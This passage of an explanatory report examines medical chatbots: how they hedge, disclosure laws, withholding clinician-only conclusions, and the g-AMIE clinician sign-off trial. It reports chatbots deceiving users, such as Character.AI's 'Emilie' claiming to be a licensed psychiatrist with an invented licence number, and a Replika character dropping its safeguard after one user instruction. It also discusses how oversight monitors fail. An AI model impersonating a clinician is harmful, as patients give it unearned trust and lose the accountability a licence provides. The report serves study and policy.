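The other objection is that people stop noticing a warning they see every time. This is a good argument against constant disclaimers, and the evidence on whether disclaimers work at all is mixed. Reis and colleagues cite one study in which disclaimers had minimal effect and another in which people who heard one were significantly more likely to contact a health professional. The objection is much weaker against caveats that appear only when the chatbot is uncertain. A chatbot should be able to say without a caveat that ibuprofen can irritate the stomach. If it hedges even that,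 patients have no reason to take its hedges seriously when they matter.

### What a useful statement of doubt contains

A patient can act on a doubt if the chatbot explains what is uncertain, why, what would settle it, and what to do in the meantime. Here is a reply to the woman with the burning and the backache that does none of this:

> You have a bladder infection. It isn't serious and should clear up in a few days if you drink plenty of water. Research shows that cranberry juice works too. I'm an AI and can make mistakes, so please consult a healthcare professional.

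It states a guess as a fact, reassures her without having asked about fever, and treats disputed research as settled. The last sentence is true and nearly useless, because it doesn't say which part might be mistaken or how soon she should see anyone. A better reply would be:

> Burning when you urinate is often a bladder infection, but because your back aches too, I can't rule out a kidney infection, which may need different treatment. I can't tell which you have from your symptoms alone, but a urine test and an examination can usually show it, so please arrange to be seen today. Do you have a fever, shivering or vomiting, or could you be pregnant? If you have a fever or shivering, or can't keep fluids down, go to an emergency department now instead of waiting for an appointment.

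The reply is uncertain about the cause but definite about what to do. Cautious chatbots tend to hedge everything equally, so their advice is often vague. In *Generative AI in consumer health*, Tilton, Caplan and Cole (2025) give two examples of tentative advice, of which only the first includes a deadline. Telling a patient that they may need to see a doctor within 48 hours meets their standard for clarity, while "You could consider seeking professional attention soon" fails it.

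The better reply contains no percentages. Denecke and Gabarron plausibly suggest that probability ranges might convey doubt more reliably than words like "probably", but a number is worth giving only if someone has checked the chatbot's numbers against what patients turned out to have. Without that check, "80% likely" is another guess stated as a fact, and the number makes it more persuasive.

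## Claiming to be human or a licensed clinician

Patients who can't judge medical advice often judge the adviser instead. They know a doctor has passed exams and can lose a licence for careless work, so they reasonably give a doctor's opinion more weight than a stranger's. A chatbot that passes for a doctor gets the same trust without the same qualifications or accountability.

### False statements and false impressions

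A chatbot can mislead people about what it is by saying something false or just leaving a false impression. In these examples, it replies to the woman with burning urination and an aching back.

| What the chatbot does | Example | What she may wrongly believe |
|---|---|---|
| Denies being an AI when asked | She asks "Is this a real person?" and it replies "Yes, I'm Sarah." | A person is writing |
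| Lets her assume a human is writing | Messages arrive from "Sarah at the clinic", with no notice that Sarah is software | A person is writing |
| Claims a licence or credential | "I'm a registered nurse." | An official body has checked the adviser's competence |
| Merely sounds like a doctor | The chat window shows the name "Dr. Sarah" and a picture of a woman in a white coat | A doctor is writing, or has at least checked the advice |

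The simplest case is a chatbot that denies being an AI when a patient asks, because it gives a false answer to a direct question. If the chatbot just doesn't mention that it is an AI, whether the patient is misled depends on the setting. Hardly anyone who opens ChatGPT thinks a person is typing, but a patient who writes to her clinic on a page where nurses have always replied will assume a nurse is replying now. On the World Health Organization portal, Pujari lists chatbots for support queries as allowed and AI that impersonates human representatives without disclosure as not allowed.

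A chatbot can admit that it is software and still falsely claim a licence, as in "I'm an AI, and I'm licensed to practise in Pennsylvania." A notice saying "You are chatting with AI" doesn't correct the false claim, because a patient might well believe that the state had licensed the software. That sounds less absurd now that Utah lets software renew prescriptions.

Any clear explanation of kidney infections will sound a little like a doctor, and a rule against sounding like one would only make chatbots worse. A rule could forbid titles and white coats without that harm, because designers add them deliberately and they give patients no information about their illness.

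### Hard cases

Doctors have long signed letters drafted by a secretary or junior colleague, and few patients would call that deception. Sending an AI-drafted reply under a doctor's name is similar if the doctor reads it, corrects it and is prepared to answer for it. If she sends drafts without opening them, her signature falsely implies that she has reviewed them. A draft she has read can still mislead if it describes thoughts she didn't have. She should delete a line such as "I've been thinking about you since your scan" unless it is true.

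A phone agent with a human-sounding voice needs a stricter rule than a text chatbot, because a caller can't scroll up to find a notice. The agent should identify itself as software in its first sentence, and again if someone else comes on the line, such as a daughter who takes the phone from her father.

Role-play is difficult because a question like "Are you licensed in Pennsylvania?" may be part of the game or sincere. The chatbot often can't tell which, but wrongly staying in character is much worse than briefly spoiling a scene, because it may persuade a sick person that a doctor has assessed them. A chatbot should therefore step out of character whenever a user who has described symptoms asks about its credentials, even if the user created the character.

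Calling a product an "AI doctor" discloses that it is software but also gives it a professional title. Athni (2026), in *Regulating AI Chatbot Impersonations of Medical Professionals*, reports that Doctronic markets itself as an AI doctor, with disclaimers that it is unlicensed, does not practise medicine and does not give medical advice. A reader could take the name to mean software that does part of a doctor's job, which is a fair description of a service that renews prescriptions but makes the disclaimers hard to believe. Athni objects that companies can profit from looking like medical authorities while avoiding the legal duties of one. "AI prescription service" would describe the renewals equally well without the title.

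### How a false identity causes harm

The most obvious harm is misplaced trust. If a chatbot calling itself "a nurse on the night team" tells the woman her kidneys are fine, she has less reason to ring the real night team. She may also act on advice she would have checked if she had known it came from software.

People also tell clinicians things they would tell almost nobody else, such as how much they drink or whether they have thought about suicide, partly because clinicians have a duty of confidentiality. A company that runs a role-play site usually doesn't have that duty, so someone who confides in its "psychiatrist" has given up private information under a false belief, even if the conversation helps.

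A patient can use a real licence number to look up the doctor, complain to the licensing board or sue. A number invented by a chatbot doesn't identify anyone, and the patient may discover this only after something has gone wrong. A patient who thinks she has already reached a nurse also has no reason to ask for one, so she reaches a human later than she would have if the chatbot had said it was a chatbot.

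There is little direct evidence of how often such claims injure people, but better evidence that a professional persona doesn't make a chatbot competent. The Petrie-Flom Center's *The Limits of Unauthorized-Practice in Regulating Mental Health AI*, by Amir, Ravitsky and Cohen, describes a test of language models and therapy chatbots that included a "Licensed CBT Therapist" (cognitive behavioural therapy) character. The testers reported that the systems mishandled psychiatric emergencies and encouraged delusional thinking, among other failures.

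### Is it wrong when the advice is good?

Suppose the chatbot's advice is exactly what a good nurse would have said. The argument that it still wrongs the patient by posing as one rests on consent:

1. Patients are entitled to decide who advises them about their health and whom they tell about it.
2. They can't make that decision if they have a false belief about who, or what, the adviser is.
3. A chatbot that claims to be a nurse deliberately creates such a belief.
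4. Good advice improves the result, but it doesn't give the patient back the decision.

A chatbot that poses as a clinician is like an impostor who performs surgery. Most people would think the impostor's patient had a serious complaint, even if the surgery went well. The deception also affects other patients, because once software often poses as nurses, people have reason to doubt real ones.

One argument against labelling AI advice is that the label can make patients worse off. If people discount good advice because it came from AI, some of them will ignore a correct instruction to go to hospital. On this view, a clinic that leaves out the label helps patients judge the advice on its merits, much as researchers hide the source of a treatment from the people rating it.

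This reply has some force against labelling every message but almost none against the rule on denials, because a patient who asks whether a person is writing has shown that the answer matters to her. The comparison with research also supports asking permission, since participants in a blinded trial agree in advance not to know which treatment they are getting. A clinic could similarly ask patients when they register whether they accept replies drafted by AI, and answer truthfully whenever they ask about a particular message. It could then leave individual messages unlabelled without deceiving anyone.

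### How disclosure changes patients' ratings

The size of the bias matters to this argument, and the most relevant experiment suggests it is small for messages from a patient's own clinic. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 1,400 members of a patient advisory group at Duke University's health system. Participants read replies to questions about a prescription refill, a side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. The researchers separately varied whether AI or a human had drafted the reply and what participants were told about its author.

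Participants rated the AI drafts about 0.3 points higher than the human replies on a five-point satisfaction scale. Learning that AI had written a reply lowered satisfaction by about 0.1 points. If the two effects add up, a labelled AI draft would score about 0.2 points higher than a human's reply, so a clinic that disclosed its use of AI would keep most of the benefit. More than three-quarters of participants were satisfied whichever author the researchers named.

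The survey used hypothetical messages, and people who join an advisory group may be unusually well disposed towards their hospital. It also couldn't measure how patients would feel if they learned months later that their doctor's messages had come from software. That reaction is probably the greater risk for a clinic that doesn't disclose its use of software.

For *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), Moritz Reis, Florian Reis and Wilfried Kunde showed 2,280 people identical medical advice, attributed to a doctor, to AI, or to a doctor working with AI. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it, when they were told AI was involved, even alongside a doctor. Labelling advice "drafted by AI, reviewed by your doctor" may therefore not reassure every patient.

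Everyone in that experiment read the same advice, so it can't show whether a label leads people to reject bad advice as well as good advice. Some extra suspicion may be justified, because when Shekar and colleagues withheld the source, readers trusted inaccurate AI answers about as much as doctors' answers. Ideally, a label would make people check doubtful advice without ignoring sound advice, but neither labelling experiment tested for that.

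Emotional support may suffer more from disclosure than information does. In January 2023 Rob Morris, a founder of the peer-support service Koko, announced on social media that about 4,000 people had received messages that GPT-3 had helped to write. By Morris's account, recipients rated these messages more highly than those written by humans alone, but the effect disappeared once people learned of GPT-3's role. This was not a controlled experiment. Still, people plausibly value sympathy largely because someone took the trouble to offer it. If so, hiding the chatbot's role would be a more serious deception in a message of sympathy than in one about a refill.

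Most of the American adults in Kikuchi's survey wanted providers to tell them about any use of AI, which also supports disclosure. A drop of a tenth of a point in ratings is a weak reason to go against their wishes.

### The Pennsylvania case against Character.AI

On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania's medical board sued the company behind Character.AI, a site where users create characters and chat with them. Governor Josh Shapiro's administration called it the first such enforcement action announced by a governor. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how a department investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and found many characters. He chose "Emilie", whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient."

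The investigator wrote that he had been feeling sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. The character mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked if it could assess whether medication might help, it replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor." It claimed to have a medical degree from Imperial College London, seven years of practice and full registration in the United Kingdom.

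He then asked whether it was licensed in Pennsylvania. The character said that it was, mentioned "a stint in Philadelphia", and gave the licence number PS306189, which is not a valid medical licence number in the state. By 17 April, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times. That figure doesn't show how many people used the character or how many of them believed it.

#### The statutes

The state relied on its Medical Practice Act, not a law about AI. One section of the Act (63 P.S. § 422.10) bars anyone but a medical doctor from practising medicine, purporting to practise it, or presenting themselves as authorised to do so, by title or otherwise. In its complaint, the state applies this to the title of psychiatrist and the false licence number.

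The other section, § 422.38, makes unlicensed practice unlawful and lets the board ask a court to stop it without showing that anyone was injured. If the court finds unlawful practice, it must bar the offender from practising until the offender obtains a licence. Software cannot obtain one, so the ban would in effect be permanent. The state asked for an order to stop the practice and announced that it was also seeking a preliminary injunction, which would apply during the case.

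This choice of law made the case easier to bring because the false claim is enough. According to the Petrie-Flom Center essay, the complaint alleges no injury and doesn't argue that Emilie's replies were medically wrong. Amir, Ravitsky and Cohen think this is probably the first time a state medical board has gone to court over a chatbot under a medical practice act.

#### Why the state sued the developer

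A user created Emilie, but the state sued only Character Technologies, which developed and runs the platform. Users have made more than 18 million characters there, so pursuing their creators one at a time would achieve little. There is also a good argument that the company is more directly responsible. A creator can write "Doctor of psychiatry" in a description, but the company's model generates the replies and probably made up the licence number.

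The company defends itself by saying that its characters are fictional. A spokesperson said the site already warned users that characters are not real and "should be treated as fiction" (White, 2026, *A state task force is hunting for misleading AI chatbots*). According to Dechert, a law firm, the company argues that someone who has been told that a conversation is fictional can't reasonably claim to have relied on it.

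This defence isn't frivolous, because an actor who plays a doctor on television doesn't practise medicine. But a television doctor doesn't ask viewers about their symptoms or offer them an assessment. The argument about reliance is also weak under the statute, because the board doesn't have to show that anyone relied on the claim or came to harm. The court will probably have to decide whether a general warning outside the conversation cancels a specific false answer inside it. A patient who has just asked for a licence number and received one would probably find the answer much more persuasive than the warning.

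#### The bankruptcy and the case's status

There appears to have been no ruling by early December 2026, and the defendant is selling its business. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company's statement on its bankruptcy filing in October, cited "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and warned that the platform would close if no acceptable buyer came forward. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), a company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition has since won the consumer platform with a bid worth over $32 million. The sale still needs a judge's approval, and The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the hearing on 7–8 December.

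Bankruptcy generally doesn't stop a state from enforcing its regulatory laws. But an order against Character Technologies may have little practical effect once another company runs the app. Pennsylvania might then have to bring the new owner into the case or file a new one.

The bankruptcy sale covers chat histories from roughly 21 million American accounts, over 2 million of them belonging to minors, according to The News International. The histories include anything users told Emilie about their depression, perhaps thinking they were talking to a psychiatrist. Forty-two state attorneys general have objected, arguing that the buyer should remain bound by the original privacy promises.

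### Spotlight PA's test of other chatbots

Chatbots on platforms other than Character.AI have also posed as doctors. In June, a month after the state announced its suit, a reporter for the news organisation Spotlight PA ran a similar test on other platforms. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* (White, 2026) describes choosing a ready-made doctor or creating one, listing invented symptoms and asking for a diagnosis. Characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI all claimed to be licensed and gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers when prompted. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim a licence under the same circumstances.

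"Dr. Jenna", a ready-made character on Talkie with more than 1,300 followers, suggested that depression might be causing the symptoms. It claimed five years of practice and gave its licence number as "12345". On Replika, where users create their own characters, the chatbot at first said it couldn't give advice and recommended a healthcare provider. It gave a licence number only after the reporter told the chatbot it was a doctor.

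Talkie's failure is more serious because Dr. Jenna was already available to anyone who searched, whereas a user who has just told Replika to be a doctor knows where the doctor came from. Replika's failure is more interesting technically because it shows that a safeguard can work by default and fail after a single instruction. The test covers one reporter's conversations, so it shows that these products could make false claims but not how often they do.

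Kindroid told White that its model produces plausible output to match the role, and would invent a case citation in the same way. This explains the mechanism but is a poor excuse, because it means the company knows its model will invent a licence number for any character set up as a physician. The three general-purpose assistants refuse requests for credentials, and a developer could fairly easily make Kindroid's model do the same.

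The companies that replied also described their products as entertainment or support, not medical services. Jennifer Kraschnewski, a doctor at Penn State, doubted that disclaimers reach users, many of whom look up their symptoms with AI as they would with a search engine. Several of the sites had put their disclaimers in the terms of service.

### What the disclosure and impersonation laws require

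Laws on this subject require disclosure that AI is involved or forbid AI to use professional titles. Few do both, so a product can comply with one kind while breaking the other.

| Law | Whom or what it covers | What it requires or forbids |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 | Clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices | A notice on AI-written messages about a patient's health, and instructions for reaching a human |
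| California AB 489 | Developers and deployers of AI | No terms or letters implying that a licensed person is providing the care |
| Oregon HB 2748 | Nonhuman entities, including AI | No use of nursing titles |
| Tennessee SB 1580 | AI systems presented as mental health professionals | No representing AI as a licensed mental or behavioural health professional |
| Utah's AI disclosure law | Businesses dealing with consumers, and licensed professionals | An honest answer when someone asks, and a notice in advance for high-risk uses |
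| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | Providers of health services | Disclosure when AI is used in a patient's care |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Companies that provide AI systems | Systems must inform people that they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious |
| CHATBOT Act (proposed, US federal) | AI systems | No impersonating licensed professionals |

#### Disclosure duties

AB 3030, in force since January 2025, requires the notice to appear at the top of a letter or email and throughout an online chat, and to be spoken at the start and end of a phone call. The law covers information about a patient's health but exempts scheduling and billing.

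It also exempts any message that a licensed or certified health professional has read and reviewed. The exemption gives clinics a good reason to have someone check each draft, and it fits the idea that a doctor who takes responsibility for a message can sign it. But it sets no standard for how careful the review must be. A hurried doctor may trust the AI too readily, a tendency called automation bias, and approve a wrong draft. The patient will then have no notice that might have prompted her to question it. The exemption also overrides the wishes of patients who want to know that AI was used even when a doctor has checked the message.

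Under a Utah law amended in 2025, a business that uses generative AI with consumers must disclose this if someone clearly asks. Members of licensed occupations must disclose it without being asked in high-risk interactions, which include those that collect health information and give personal advice that someone might rely on for a medical decision. A separate Utah law requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI before the user can begin, again when the user returns after seven days away, and whenever the user asks. The seven-day rule is sensible because people in long relationships with companion bots soon forget a notice shown only on the first day.

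Texas requires whoever provides the treatment to tell the patient no later than the day the service begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. Unlike California's law, Texas's has no general exemption for work that a clinician has reviewed.

Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to design AI systems so that people learn they are dealing with AI by their first interaction at the latest, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. ChatGPT might well qualify for this exception, but a phone agent with a convincing voice would not. The duty covers systems that interact directly with people, so it probably doesn't apply to an AI draft that a doctor edits and sends. It also doesn't cover licences, so a chatbot could say it was AI, claim to be a registered psychiatrist, and still meet this particular duty.

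#### Laws on professional titles

California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, targets the claim to be a licensed clinician. It makes the state's existing restrictions on professional titles enforceable against companies that develop or deploy AI, covering both their advertising and what the software does. It also forbids wording that implies a licensed human is providing the advice. Athni gives the letters MD and RN as examples. A state would have a much easier case against a character like Emilie under this law, because it explicitly names developers and a court wouldn't have to interpret an older statute broadly to cover them.

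The name "AI doctor" is harder to classify under AB 489. It doesn't imply that a human is providing the care, so the law's second part may not apply. The first part might, because California already limits who can advertise as a doctor.

Oregon and Tennessee chose narrower lists of titles. Oregon's covers nurses, so that law forbids "AI nurse" but not "AI doctor". Tennessee treats violations as deceptive trade practices. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) includes Tennessee, although Athni describes its law as a rule about what software claims to be. The law might therefore treat a therapy chatbot that doesn't claim to be licensed differently from one that does.

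The CHATBOT Act (HR 7985), a bill introduced in the House of Representatives that has not become law, would forbid AI systems across the United States from impersonating licensed professionals. It would cover only explicit claims, which companies already have the strongest incentive to remove. A chatbot can provide something very like psychiatric care without ever mentioning a licence, as the Petrie-Flom Center essay points out about the Pennsylvania case. A lawsuit reported in CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* addresses this harder problem, alleging that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health.

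A New York bill, S7263A, would prevent companies from escaping liability by notifying users that they are talking to a chatbot. Violations could cost up to $15,000 a day. Dechert reports that the bill passed the state senate in May and went to the Assembly. Under a law like this, Character.AI's warning that its characters are fiction would not protect the company if a character still gave patients advice that only a licensed professional may give.

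## Showing patients conclusions meant for clinicians

A clinician-only conclusion is an inference about a patient that software makes for a professional to judge, and that no professional has judged yet. It could be a differential diagnosis, a draft treatment plan, a heart attack risk score, or a suspicion that someone at home is hurting the patient. An intake assistant can withhold these conclusions from a patient and still be honest about being software.

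Unlike the ban on diagnosing, this rule allows the software to work out what the patient may have, and restricts only who sees the answer and when. Suppose a woman reports burning urination and an aching back, and the software lists kidney infection first and kidney stones second. Showing her that list before her doctor has read it breaks the rule. Once the doctor approves it, the list is ordinary medical advice.

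A patient can see her own account of her symptoms, and she is the best person to correct it. The usual format for clinical notes, the SOAP note, makes it fairly easy to separate this account from conclusions meant for clinicians. It has four parts: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (measurements and examination findings), assessment (what the clinician thinks is wrong) and plan (what to do about it). The software can show her the subjective part straight away, but it has to hold back its assessment and plan at first.

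*Critical conversations* (Collins, Fackler and colleagues, 2025) proposes a chatbot for children's intensive care that would work much like this. Families would check the summary of their child's history before staff received it, but the chatbot would withhold possible diagnoses until the medical team had reviewed them. Staff might need an authorisation code to see the diagnoses, or a separate model might generate them from the finished history.

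### How conclusions leak

The simplest way for a clinician-only conclusion to reach a patient is through a patient portal, a website or app where many hospitals publish notes and results soon after they are filed. If the software files its draft as a note, the patient may read it before the doctor does, even if the chatbot followed every rule in the conversation.

A summary written for the patient can also reveal diagnoses meant for the clinician. g-AMIE, the Google system built around clinician sign-off, ends each interview by summarising what the patient has told it. By then, the software has added a list of candidate diagnoses to the model's instructions, so the model could easily turn "you've lost weight" into "you've lost weight, which raises concern about cancer". Collins and colleagues suggest generating the diagnoses in a separate model, which would keep them out of the instructions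 for the model that writes to the patient.

A chatbot's questions can also reveal what it suspects, and this is harder to fix. A man with a cough who is asked about weight loss, night sweats and coughing up blood can guess what the software suspects. Dropping these questions would be much worse, because they find dangerous diseases. Explaining them helps patients trust a chatbot, but "I'm asking because this could be cancer" discloses a conclusion meant for the clinician. The chatbot can truthfully say "These questions help the doctor decide how soon to see you", which reveals much less.

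Even a refusal can reveal a chatbot's conclusion. When a patient actor asked g-AMIE whether the problem could be something serious like cancer, it replied that it understood the worry but couldn't discuss specific possibilities. That reply is safe only if every patient who asks gets it. If the chatbot reassures people with colds but tells everyone else that it can't discuss the matter, patients who get the refusal will infer that they may have something serious.

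### What a leak can do to a patient

A differential diagnosis consists mostly of diseases the patient doesn't have. Doctors use it to decide what to check, but a patient who reads it late at night may think she has every disease on the list and have nobody to ask until morning.

She may also act on the draft. If she takes leftover antibiotics because it mentions a kidney infection, they can make her urine test harder to interpret. A man who reads the software's plan to stop his blood thinner might stop taking it that evening, before his doctor rejects the plan.

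A less obvious harm is that patients may start hiding information. Someone who sees "possible opioid misuse" in a draft may understate how many tablets they take when a nurse asks. If the suspicion was right, the clinician has lost the best chance of an honest answer. Showing the patient a mistaken suspicion needlessly damages their trust.

There is little direct evidence on any of this for AI drafts. The closest evidence is about test results in patient portals, which a doctor may not have seen either. Unlike AI drafts, though, those results are based on laboratory measurements.

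### Suspected self-harm and abuse

Hiding a suspicion of self-harm from the patient gains little, because she already knows whether she has been thinking about it. The software can ask her directly. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI coach from Grow Therapy, an American mental health company, handles such cases. Clients have had 352,649 conversations with the coach between therapy sessions. A second language model screens each message for signs of self-harm, psychosis, partner violence or a medical emergency. If the concern is mild, the coach checks how the client is doing. If it is serious, the software pauses the conversation, shows a crisis line and notifies the therapist, who decides whether to restore access.

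The client can tell from the pause that something has raised an alarm. That is right for someone in danger, but a client who learns that certain words end the conversation may avoid those words next time. False alarms make this problem worse. Clinicians who reviewed the coach's conversations found that it was unnecessarily sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources, and the company adjusted its thresholds. It seems fair to tell clients at the start what the software will pass on to their therapist.

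Partner violence is different because someone other than the patient may be reading the screen. Asking a woman "Do you feel safe at home?" is dangerous if her partner is next to her, so the chatbot should first ask whether she can talk privately. It should also keep any suspicion of violence out of summaries, notifications, and any portal that someone else has the password to.

When child abuse is suspected, the parent typing the answers may be the suspect, and usually has access to the child's record. The software should alert a clinician through a channel the parent can't see. A clinician must assess the case before anyone acts, because an accusation based on a model's mistake about a bruise could do a family great harm.

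### The g-AMIE trial

Vedadi and colleagues ran the most detailed test of clinician sign-off. Patient actors played each of 60 invented scenarios three times by text, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant (clinicians who often work under a doctor's supervision). Each of the two comparison groups had 20 clinicians, who had to follow the same rule as g-AMIE and take the history without giving individualised medical advice.

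g-AMIE interviewed the patient, formed a provisional differential diagnosis and asked further questions to test it, while a second program checked each reply for advice. It then wrote a SOAP note and a draft message to the patient, which gave the proposed diagnosis and next steps. The human clinicians wrote the same two documents.

A more experienced physician reviewed each case without knowing who or what had written it. The researchers designed the review screen with ten doctors and call it a clinician cockpit. It shows the transcript, the note and the draft message side by side. The reviewer could edit the note and the message, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. Independent physicians then graded the results.

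| | g-AMIE | Primary care physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger signs covered in the interview | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Top diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Graders rated overall quality after review favourably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

g-AMIE's full list of possible conditions included the right one 91.7% of the time. The actors also preferred g-AMIE, including on empathy. Physicians took about 40% less time to review one of its cases than to conduct a complete text consultation, but the consultation time came from an earlier study. Reviewing g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviewing the human clinicians' cases, probably because its notes were longer.

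These are good results for g-AMIE, but they don't show that it is better than doctors working normally. Physicians learn to discuss possible diagnoses as they take a history, and those in the study had to suppress that habit in a typed conversation without training. The researchers warn against using the comparison to judge either group. The diagnostic accuracy figures come from an automated grader that runs on Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same model as g-AMIE. This is probably a minor problem, because the grader could check against the correct answers and the human graders also rated g-AMIE's diagnoses higher.

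### When the reviewer makes the draft worse

Worryingly, the physicians' edits made g-AMIE's diagnoses worse more often than better. According to the graders, the edits lowered the quality of the diagnoses in 13 of the 60 scenarios (21.7%), raised it in 4 (6.7%), and left it about the same in 43. Review improved the human clinicians' diagnoses more often, in 20.0% of the physicians' cases and 16.7% of the other group's.

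Part of this may be a statistical effect, since a good list of diagnoses has more room to get worse than a poor one. Some of it may be a matter of taste, since reviewers often shortened g-AMIE's notes by deleting the reasons for its diagnoses, and a grader might have wanted those reasons. The reviewers also made useful changes that the scores may not reflect. In one case, g-AMIE had overlooked the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Reviewers were consistently able to correct errors of this kind, which also appeared in the human clinicians' notes. They also added urgent referrals and safety advice.

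The graders were even less happy with the final decisions, approving of only 50.0% for g-AMIE, and 40.0% and 28.3% in the comparison groups. In 43.3% of g-AMIE's cases, they thought the reviewer hadn't edited the patient message appropriately, and in the remaining 6.7% that there wasn't enough information to decide. So the 93.3% acceptance rate shows that reviewers were willing to send the messages, not that the messages were right. The agreement rates from Utah's prescription pilot have a similar weakness.

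In interviews, reviewers described the editing as mentally demanding. They also wanted options besides sending a message or booking a consultation, such as phoning the patient, ordering a test or calling an ambulance. They would probably do better with training and an improved screen.

### What clinician sign-off guarantees

Sign-off guarantees that a licensed person authorised the message and can be held to account for it. Whether it also makes the message more accurate depends on how many of the software's errors the reviewer fixes and how many new ones they introduce. If *e* is the share of drafts that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong drafts the reviewer corrects, and *s* the share of right drafts the reviewer spoils, then the share of messages that are wrong after review is

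$$e(1-c) + (1-e)s$$

Suppose a reviewer corrects 60% of the wrong drafts and spoils 5% of the right ones. These figures are invented, but they show what happens as the software improves:

| Wrong before review | Errors missed | Errors introduced | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.0% | 4.0% | 12.0% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 4.5% | 8.5% |
| 5% | 2.0% | 4.8% | 6.8% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 5.0% | 5.4% |

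This reviewer helps if more than about 7.7% of the drafts are wrong, and does net harm below that. The calculation treats all errors as equal, but a reviewer who catches a missed heart attack is well worth having even if they introduce several small faults.

Rubber-stamping is the opposite failure, where the reviewer approves everything and *c* falls towards zero. Scult and colleagues point to decades of research in which even motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than 30 minutes. As software gets more accurate, its errors become rarer, and reviewing its output becomes more like that task. They conclude that having a clinician check every output fails at scale and may reduce safety.

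Their alternative is to have a language model score every conversation and to send clinicians the safety alerts, the low scores, the unusually long conversations and a random sample of the rest. Without the random sample, nobody would see the errors that the scoring model misses. This is a sensible way to supervise a coach that isn't allowed to diagnose or prescribe, but it is much less suitable for messages containing a diagnosis, because the patient will have read them before anyone checks them. The five authors didn't test their approach against full review, and three of them work for Grow Therapy.

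Other companies take a middle approach. At Alan, a French health company, a doctor must rate each reply from the chatbot Mo within 15 minutes and can edit the reply or take over, according to Vedadi and colleagues. K Health's intake chatbot prepares a first differential diagnosis and possible treatments, but a physician must explicitly review any prescription before the company issues it. Alan's approach needs a doctor available throughout the conversation, which limits how many patients it can serve.

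A clinic that relies on sign-off could measure *c* and *s* itself by adding drafts with known errors to the queue, counting how many the reviewers catch, and having other clinicians compare drafts before and after editing. It could also ask reviewers to write down their own diagnosis before they see the software's, which would make it harder to approve drafts without checking them but use up some of the time saved.

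### The patient's right to the record

Withholding a conclusion from the patient it concerns requires a good reason, and American law has moved firmly towards giving patients access. Since April 2021, a federal rule has required that patients who ask for their test results, medication lists and clinical notes get nearly all of them electronically without unnecessary delay. Interfering with that access without a legal justification is called information blocking.

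According to *FAQ Topics* (2021) from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the agency responsible for the rule, a general policy of delaying lab results for any length of time so that a clinician can review them first or tell the patient in person would likely count as interference. A related answer in *FAQ Topics* explains that a clinic doesn't have to send out results that nobody has requested. Once a patient asks, however, she may get access at the same time as her doctor.

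The information-blocking rule has an exception for preventing harm. According to the American College of Physicians' *Information blocking supplemental material*, it covers a risk to life or physical safety, or of "substantial harm", which the physician must judge case by case. It could apply when the physician suspects partner violence and the partner reads the portal. Curi, an insurer that advises doctors, warns that emotional harm alone doesn't justify withholding a note or result. According to the American College of Physicians' *Things to Know about Information Blocking*, whoever withholds information must prove that an exception applies, though psychotherapy notes are outside the rule.

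Federal policy is still moving in this direction. In December 2025 the health department proposed tightening the exceptions, as McDermott Will & Schulte's *ASTP's HTI-5 relaxes certification criteria while tightening information blocking exceptions* (2026) reports. A November 2026 rule under the federal health privacy law is meant to give patients faster access to their records and more ways to receive and share them, according to Scripps News' *Getting your medical records could soon be faster under new HIPAA rule* (2026).

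### Do patients want results before a doctor has seen them?

Steitz, Turer and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives of Patients About Immediate Access to Test Results*, surveyed 8,139 people who used patient portals at four American academic medical centres. Of those who answered the relevant question, 95.7% wanted their results as soon as they were available, even if no clinician had reviewed them. Among people whose results had been abnormal, the figure was 95.3%.

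Only 7.5% of respondents were more worried after seeing their results, though this rose to about one in six among those whose results weren't clearly normal. Of those who looked before hearing from a clinician, 45.9% were less worried. Some patients may have learned their results only through the portal, since 12.6% of those who had viewed results said that nobody had contacted them.

The sample was not typical. Only 18.8% of the people invited took part, their median age was 64, and all of them had used a portal. Most also said that a doctor or nurse had explained the reason for the test beforehand, so they had some idea what the result might mean.

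Patients who want to see their results also do not always understand them. In *Patient-Reported Experiences With Viewing and Understanding Test Results in Patient Portals*, Richwine, Steitz and Everson (2026) analysed a national survey from 2024. Of the patients tested in the past year, 58% saw results before hearing from their clinician. Only 66% of that group felt they understood the results well, and the figure fell to 53% among people with the lowest digital literacy. By comparison, 89% of patients with a recent visit said clinicians usually or always explained things clearly.

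Cancer seems to change people's preferences. Most of the more than 2,400 cancer patients in one survey preferred to hear a diagnosis from their doctor rather than from a portal, according to a report that appears with Reynolds's (2026) opinion essay, *The diagnosis came before the doctor called*. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier survey, because someone can prefer a phone call from her doctor and still not want to wait three days for it.

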